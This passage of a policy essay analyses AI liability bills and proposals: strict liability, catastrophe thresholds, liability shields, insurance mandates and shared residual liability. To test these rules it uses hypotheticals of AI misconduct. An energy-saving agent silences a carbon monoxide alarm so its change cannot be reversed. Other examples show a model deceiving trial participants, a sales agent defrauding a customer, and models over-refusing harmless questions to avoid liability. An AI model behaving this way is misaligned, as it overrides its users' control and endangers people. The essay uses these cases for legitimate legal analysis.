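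The developer would be strictly liable if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a sane adult done it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Only people who were not using the model could bring a claim.

Many torts depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was. Under A8833, if a person who acted as the model did in similar circumstances would have had the relevant state of mind, the court presumes that the model had it too. The developer may offer evidence to the contrary, perhaps records showing that the model's sources supported the false statement, but it may not argue that AI systems have no mental states.

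The developer has a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. "Strict liability" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the developer is liable only if the model's conduct falls below that standard. The developer's own care is irrelevant, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness however well it trained them. A related defence covers "capabilities failures", where the model performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a human.

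The bill matches the strict liability part of Weil's programme and leaves out the rest. In his clinical trial example, the participants were not users, and deceiving and coercing them would be tortious if a person did it. They could collect their $10 million without proving that the developer was careless, as long as the people running the trial could not reasonably have anticipated the deception. They could not collect the other $2 billion, because the bill has no provision for punitive damages. It doesn't require insurance either.

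A8833 would not help the water utility in the SB 1047 example either, because the attacker intended the harm. It would exclude the harm caused by a terrorist who uses a model to make a biological weapon for the same reason. A bill with no threshold can therefore still exclude many of the catastrophes that the thresholds were written to cover.

BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) records the bill as in committee on January 7, 2026, and shows no vote in either chamber.

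### Rhode Island's two attempts

Representatives in Rhode Island had introduced almost the same text in January 2025, a little over four months before Bores introduced his bill. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) has the same limit to non-users, the same presumption and the same defences. It adds models that another company made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It also covers lightly modified copies, but only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million. A copy that cost $5 million to fine-tune seems to fit neither category, unless someone also combined it with other software.

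The 2026 version is much broader. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) drops the size requirement, so a small company's model would count, and it lets users sue. Plaintiffs would also no longer have to show that users and intermediaries could not have anticipated the conduct, only that they neither intended it nor caused it through negligence, which is easier to prove.

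But the 2026 Rhode Island bill makes meeting the human standard of care an "absolute defense", including against claims under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a medical model misses a tumour that a competent doctor might also have missed, and the developer had ignored a cheap fix that would have caught it. The patient's family could still try an ordinary negligence claim over the missing fix under A8833, because the defence there applies only to strict liability. The Rhode Island bill would block that claim, leaving some people with small injuries worse off than if there were no AI statute.

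The drafting is also unfinished. The defence refers to a "covered model", a term the 2026 text no longer defines. The sponsors' 2025 and 2026 bills both went to the House Judiciary Committee on introduction.

### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute, which had thought SB 1047's $500 million figure too high, published a strict liability bill of its own in July 2026 with a higher one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) applies when a frontier model causes one of the following:

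- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no figure attached.

The change is less inconsistent than it looks, because the institute's complaint in 2024 was partly about predicting the damage in advance, and losses are easier to count after an accident. The last item also covers smaller events, so the $40 million attack on the water utility might qualify. Unlike A8833, the bill has no exception for harm that a user intended.

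Deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models can be added together over twelve months to meet the threshold, whereas SB 53 counts only single incidents. A hundred unrelated suicides after conversations with one company's chatbots could therefore be enough, if each family proved causation. After 99 deaths, every family has to prove fault or a defect. It is hard to see why a hundredth death within the year should remove that requirement for all of them.

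The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". That does not fit the doctrine well, because courts call blasting abnormally dangerous for the risk it creates, and a blaster is liable even if the only damage is one cracked wall. The bill is less clear than the summary. Section 5(a) declares frontier development abnormally dangerous under the state's common law, without mentioning a minimum level of harm, and section 8 preserves common-law claims. A plaintiff with a $50,000 loss could argue that these sections together make the developer strictly liable. The developer would reply that this reading makes the threshold pointless, and a court might well agree.

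Without strict liability, claims for smaller harms would rely on negligence or product liability. The institute's companion bill makes product liability claims easier by declaring frontier models products, and it sets no minimum harm. If a state passed both bills, the threshold would mainly determine whether a victim has to prove a defect. But neither bill requires insurance, so Weil's objection about judgment-proof developers applies to the largest harms.

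### Can ordinary tort handle the smaller harms?

Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, finds two serious gaps in it. This weakens an argument legislators can make for attaching duties only to catastrophes, which is that negligence already covers everything else.

Negligence law protects people fairly broadly against physical injury but only in narrow circumstances against purely economic or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly developed sales agent that defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress. A human who did these things could be liable for an intentional tort. The developer would not be liable under existing negligence law, because it had no duty to prevent those kinds of loss, and there is no human wrongdoer to sue instead. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole".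 He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be an intentional tort or crime if a person did it.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this problem. The same rule would apply to a fraud that cost customers $2 billion as to one that cost $2,000. Ordinary tort can therefore leave losses of any size uncompensated, not only those too large for a company to pay.

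The other gap is proof of breach. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, the family could probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search costs money, and the uncertainty lowers the developer's settlement offer. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which clearly flawed behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury without other evidence of breach. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Courts could identify a malfunction by comparing the model's behaviour with torts and crimes, with society's clear safety expectations, or with the developer's stated intentions for the model. Published descriptions of how a model should behave would be quite useful to plaintiffs under that last test.

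California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem and fills neither of Ramakrishnan's gaps. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, whatever the size of the loss. The plaintiff still has to prove duty, breach and causation, and the defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

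Ramakrishnan's proposals are surprisingly similar to A8833, since both compare the model's conduct with human wrongdoing. But a careful developer still pays under A8833, while under the malfunction doctrine it can avoid liability by persuading the jury that it did nothing wrong.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses would make its model refuse too many harmless questions. Weil would address such worries by subsidising the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer would get a general subsidy whether or not its model refused, so it would still have an incentive to avoid liability by refusing. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would fix this, but he doubts that any government could run one. His reply seems right to me about misuse,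 but it has much less force against A8833, which already excludes harm that the user intended or should have anticipated.

Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but doubts that anyone could draw the line. A model that can attack infrastructure by itself, killing thousands or doing billions of dollars of damage, is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. He sees these as differences of degree, and thinks negligence law can require more care as the risk grows. He does not apply the argument to casualty or dollar figures, but it carries over easily, since a risk of $900 million in damage calls for almost as much care as a risk of $1.1 billion.

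### A $5 million injury

Suppose a property manager in New York asks an AI agent built on a frontier model to reduce a building's energy bill. The agent switches off the ventilation in the underground garage and silences the carbon monoxide alarm so nobody will reverse the change. A visitor suffers brain damage and $5 million in losses.

The loss is half of 1 percent of RAISE's $1 billion threshold, and one person is hurt, while the threshold for injuries is more than 50 people. The developer may still have to report the accident within 72 hours if it counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The visitor gets nothing from the statute, though the state can collect up to $1 million for a first violation if the developer fails to report.

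In negligence, she avoids the remedial black hole because her injury is physical. She has to show that the developer omitted a reasonable precaution, such as training the agent to leave alarms alone, and that the precaution would have prevented the accident. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of winning, and experts and document searches would cost $600,000. Her expected recovery is about $2 million, so her claim is worth about $1.4 million after costs. If her injury were $1 million, with the same odds and costs, the expected recovery would be only $400,000, and no sensible lawyer would take the case. If a malfunction doctrine cut the costs to $200,000, the smaller claim would be worth bringing again. The cost of proof matters most for modest injuries, which a catastrophe threshold leaves to ordinary tort.

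She could also sue the property manager for negligence. If he had ignored warnings about the agent, that would help her case against him but could defeat a claim against the developer under A8833, which makes the developer strictly liable only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the conduct.

If he could not have, she would have a strong claim under A8833. She was not a user, and a building engineer who silenced a carbon monoxide alarm to save electricity would plainly be negligent. The developer would owe her the full $5 million however carefully it had trained the model. If the manager had been in the garage, he would have had no claim under A8833, because he was the user. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would help neither of them unless the same developer's models had seriously injured another 499 people within the year.

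## Thresholds that remove liability or move it to others

In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill used a catastrophe threshold as a liability shield, a statutory rule that protects a defendant from suits it would otherwise face. A visitor hurt in an Illinois garage could still have sued, because the bill abolished only much larger claims.

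The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from either someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be liable for it if the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model at release.

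### The cliff at $1 billion

Suppose a developer meets those conditions but carelessly releases an AI agent that breaks into company networks by itself and destroys $900 million of property. If the victims prove negligence, the developer owes them $900 million. If the agent destroys $1 billion of property instead, the developer owes nothing. A bakery that lost $50,000 in either attack could recover only after the smaller one.

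At trial, the two sides would then reverse their usual positions. The victims' lawyers would argue that the total damage was under $1 billion, and the developer's lawyers would argue that it was more.

The shield also distorts developers' incentives before an accident. Under Learned Hand's formula, a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion loss justifies spending up to $20 million on prevention. A developer shielded from liability for that loss would save nothing in damages by preventing it, while a 1 percent chance of a $900 million loss, below the threshold, would still expose it to $9 million in expected damages. Some precautions would even increase its liability. A safeguard that stops an attack early might cut the damage from $1.2 billion to $800 million, and the developer would then owe $800 million instead of nothing. Developers have other reasons to prevent disasters, such as protecting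 their reputations, but the shield would counteract those reasons.

The Illinois drafters also did not require the 100 deaths or injuries to come from a single incident, so a developer could have tried to add separate injuries together to escape liability altogether. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill combines separate injuries so that victims can reach strict liability.

The shield covered only developers, so the bakery could still sue a business that had carelessly deployed the agent. That business would probably have less money than the developer and know less about the model. If the agent had escaped from the developer's own computers, the bakery might have nobody else to sue.

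### What developers had to do in return

The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what it did to reduce them and how it protected the model from theft. It also had to explain "whether and how" outside experts would assess the risks, so a developer could apparently answer that they would not. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

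A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Section 25 also accepted compliance with another state's similar framework, so a developer that obeyed California's SB 53 could have claimed an immunity in Illinois that California did not grant.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes Weil calling the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so he is not a neutral observer. But his objection follows from his general theory that existing law deters the largest harms least, since the bill would have removed what deterrence there was.

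Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. She thought intent would be very hard to prove and recklessness somewhat easier, for instance if a developer released a model even though its own tests had shown that the model could help build a weapon. A recklessness standard has the drawback of favouring developers who know less about their models.

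OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and the company hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, which later became SB 315.

In May, OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill would help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require developers to publish anything. The protocol and the report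 were conditions for receiving the shield, so without the shield a developer could have ignored both.

The Illinois General Assembly's record for *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote on the bill, which the Senate sent back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

### Dean Ball's case for a shield

The case for protecting developers is better when a customer does the harm. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, and the developer cannot know what each one intends. Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse harmless questions applies here too.

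The developer also cannot easily tell what the law expects of it. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually excuse a manufacturer when it could not have foreseen the misuse of its product. Some courts have protected manufacturers, including gun makers, even when the misuse was foreseeable. States differ on this and may differ on AI as well.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, and the body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

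Ball accepts that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the costs they impose on others. He imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, and argues that it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with each one while the developer did nothing.

He doubts that a single government regulator should supervise them. It would be open to lobbying by AI companies and by professions that fear competition from AI, and it might lack money and modern technology, as he says of the federal bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Private bodies could compete with one another and, he expects, adopt new tools faster.

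Ball's shield has no threshold at which liability changes abruptly, because it depends on who did the harm, not how large it was. A certified developer would owe the water utility nothing for the cyberattack, even if the damage had been $40 billion instead of $40 million. The visitor in the garage could still sue, because the property manager did not misuse the agent.

SB 3444 drew a very different line. Half of its definition covered models that act without meaningful human intervention, where there may be no customer to blame. Ball's argument therefore supports at most the other half, which covers weapons, and even there it doesn't justify starting the protection at $1 billion. He criticises thresholds based on a model's size because they soon go out of date, but that is a separate question from how much damage a model does.

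Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. The California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules* describes a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney that would create voluntary panels to test AI programs. In May 2026, Transformer reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations assess AI systems.

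### Why a shield may weaken safety work

van der Merwe and colleagues had discussed conditional liability shields nearly a year before Ball's paper appeared. They thought such a shield might be a reasonable way to balance safety and innovation, unlike the broad protection that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms for what their users post. But they warned that a company with a conditional shield has less reason to do more than its conditions require. Safety practices could then stop improving, which would be especially unfortunate while so little is known about making AI safe.

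Suppose a certified developer discovers a safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent an expected $20 million of harm from misuse. If the certifying body does not require the safeguard, paying for it would not reduce the developer's liability. Without the liability shield that comes with certification, a jury might find the developer negligent for leaving it out.

Ball could answer that a good private body would soon add the safeguard to its standard, but a developer choosing among several bodies might prefer one that doesn't. His proposal includes protections against this race to the bottom, and their success depends largely on how strictly the government supervises the bodies it authorises. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that an industry can influence a central regulator more easily than it can influence lawsuits, because many courts in different states decide them. A liability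 shield gives up some of that protection against industry influence.

Certifiers are also limited in what they can demand, because joining is voluntary and a developer will accept a costly standard only if it fears lawsuits more. When a harm far exceeds the developer's assets, the shield saves the developer no more than it could have paid. Ball's scheme therefore needs a fairly strong background threat of liability, even though its purpose is to let developers escape part of that threat.

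### The nuclear model

Other proposals set the threshold at what a company or its insurer can pay. The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and requires reactor operators to carry insurance. If one operator's insurance runs out, the others contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Congress has promised to consider how to handle losses beyond that, but the Act does not guarantee that victims will be compensated for them.

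Under a similar law for AI with a $20 billion limit, the industry and its insurers would pay all of a $5 billion loss. They would pay $20 billion of a $30 billion loss, and the remaining $10 billion would fall on the victims or, if Congress agreed to cover it, on taxpayers.

Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people, because it leaves the public with the tail risk, meaning the small chance of an extremely large loss. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control that risk by other means. He thinks they cannot yet do the same for AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the tail risk. (He presents the nuclear model as a suggestion of van der Merwe and colleagues, but their article mentions the Act only as an example of a statute that changed the common law.)

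The objection is weaker when the developer could not pay the full damages anyway. If a developer has only $20 billion, the last $10 billion of a $30 billion award goes unpaid with or without a legal limit. The limit matters when the developer could have paid more, and it could also block the punitive damages that Weil wants after a near miss.

### Critical AI Occurrences

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, adapted the nuclear model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might identify them by a dollar threshold, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon involved or what was damaged, such as critical infrastructure.

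The developer would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a cap, and insurance would be compulsory. This liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the company that deployed the model. Smaller accidents that posed no such danger would stay under ordinary tort law.

Trout would cap developers' liability, but well above what they could pay from their own funds. Suppose a developer with $8 billion caused a $30 billion disaster. If it were uninsured, victims suing in negligence could collect at most $8 billion, and only if they proved their case. Under Trout's scheme, with a cap of $20 billion, they would receive $20 billion from the developer and its insurer without proving fault. He envisages government reinsurance or indemnity for strictly uninsurable risks. If that support covered the last $10 billion, taxpayers would bear that loss.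 Otherwise, the victims would.

His definition includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so it would cover many of Weil's near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to make a biological weapon. Victims of these events could recover damages under strict liability, but the proposal does not include Weil's extra damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

The two also disagree about very high caps. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably only lead developers to do less, without making them more careful. Weil wants liability to affect whether a company builds a dangerous system at all, so a developer that holds back because the risk is too expensive is responding as he intends.

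### When insurers reduce risk

Trout's scheme relies on insurers to make developers safer, but they may not. Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers have also sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to hide information that could help a plaintiff.

The nuclear industry is a somewhat encouraging example. According to Trout, its liability insurer sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. The operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

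Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can help most where companies would otherwise take far too little care, perhaps because the companies could not pay for a disaster, are racing competitors or have overconfident founders. They can help less with small risks and with accidents that injure a company's own customers, since the market already gives the company a reason to avoid those.

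Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual that covers a few large developers. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. He doubts that such a market would form without legislation. He now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which may affect his view of insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

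A specialist insurer would add little on routine accidents, and covering them might distract it from the rare ones, which is a fairly good reason to put a high threshold in an insurance mandate. The argument does not support excusing a careless developer from smaller claims, which would remain under ordinary tort.

A cap also limits the insurer's incentive to improve safety. An insurer that owes at most $20 billion loses the same amount in a $30 billion disaster as in a $3 trillion one. Its inspections would still make the larger disaster less likely if the same precautions prevent both. Otherwise, Weil's objection to Price-Anderson applies to the insurer too.

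### Making competitors pay the excess

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the other frontier companies together cover damages that the responsible company cannot pay. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a competitor that has failed.

If the responsible company could pay only $20 billion of a $30 billion judgment, its competitors would owe the other $10 billion. Each would pay in proportion to its risk, so companies with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the competitors' combined risk would pay $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. The victims would receive the full $30 billion as long as those companies could pay. The responsible company would pay alone for a loss below $20 billion.

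Friedman hopes that companies would then watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer. At present, a company that slows down to work on safety may fall behind its rivals. If it had to pay for their disasters, it would have a reason to help prevent them. He suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate without legal risk.

Friedman considers several possible triggers for shifting liability to a company's competitors, including a fixed dollar amount. Suppose the trigger is $20 billion and a company with $50 billion faces a $30 billion judgment. It would pay $20 billion and leave the other $10 billion to its competitors, even though it could afford the whole sum. That gives it less reason to be careful. Friedman thinks the cleanest solution is to shift liability only after the company has exhausted its ability to pay, so that the threshold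 depends on the company and not on a figure in the statute.

He also sees a case for acting earlier, because the failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough or a foreign rival might acquire its assets. The competitors' payments could then be loans that the company must repay. The worry about foreign buyers seems reasonable, but a company that has just caused a $30 billion disaster is unlikely to deserve special trust on safety.

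Measuring riskiness would be difficult. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These are easy to count, but they mostly measure size. Weil had objected to SB 1047's penalties for much the same reason. Under Friedman's formula, a large, careful company could pay more than a small, reckless one. Companies may also find it hard to supervise rivals who guard their research closely.

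Friedman's plan raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a worse pandemic could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The plan also depends on a court first finding a company liable. Under a shield like the one in SB 3444, a careless developer that had published its documents would owe nothing for a $30 billion critical harm, so its competitors would owe nothing either.
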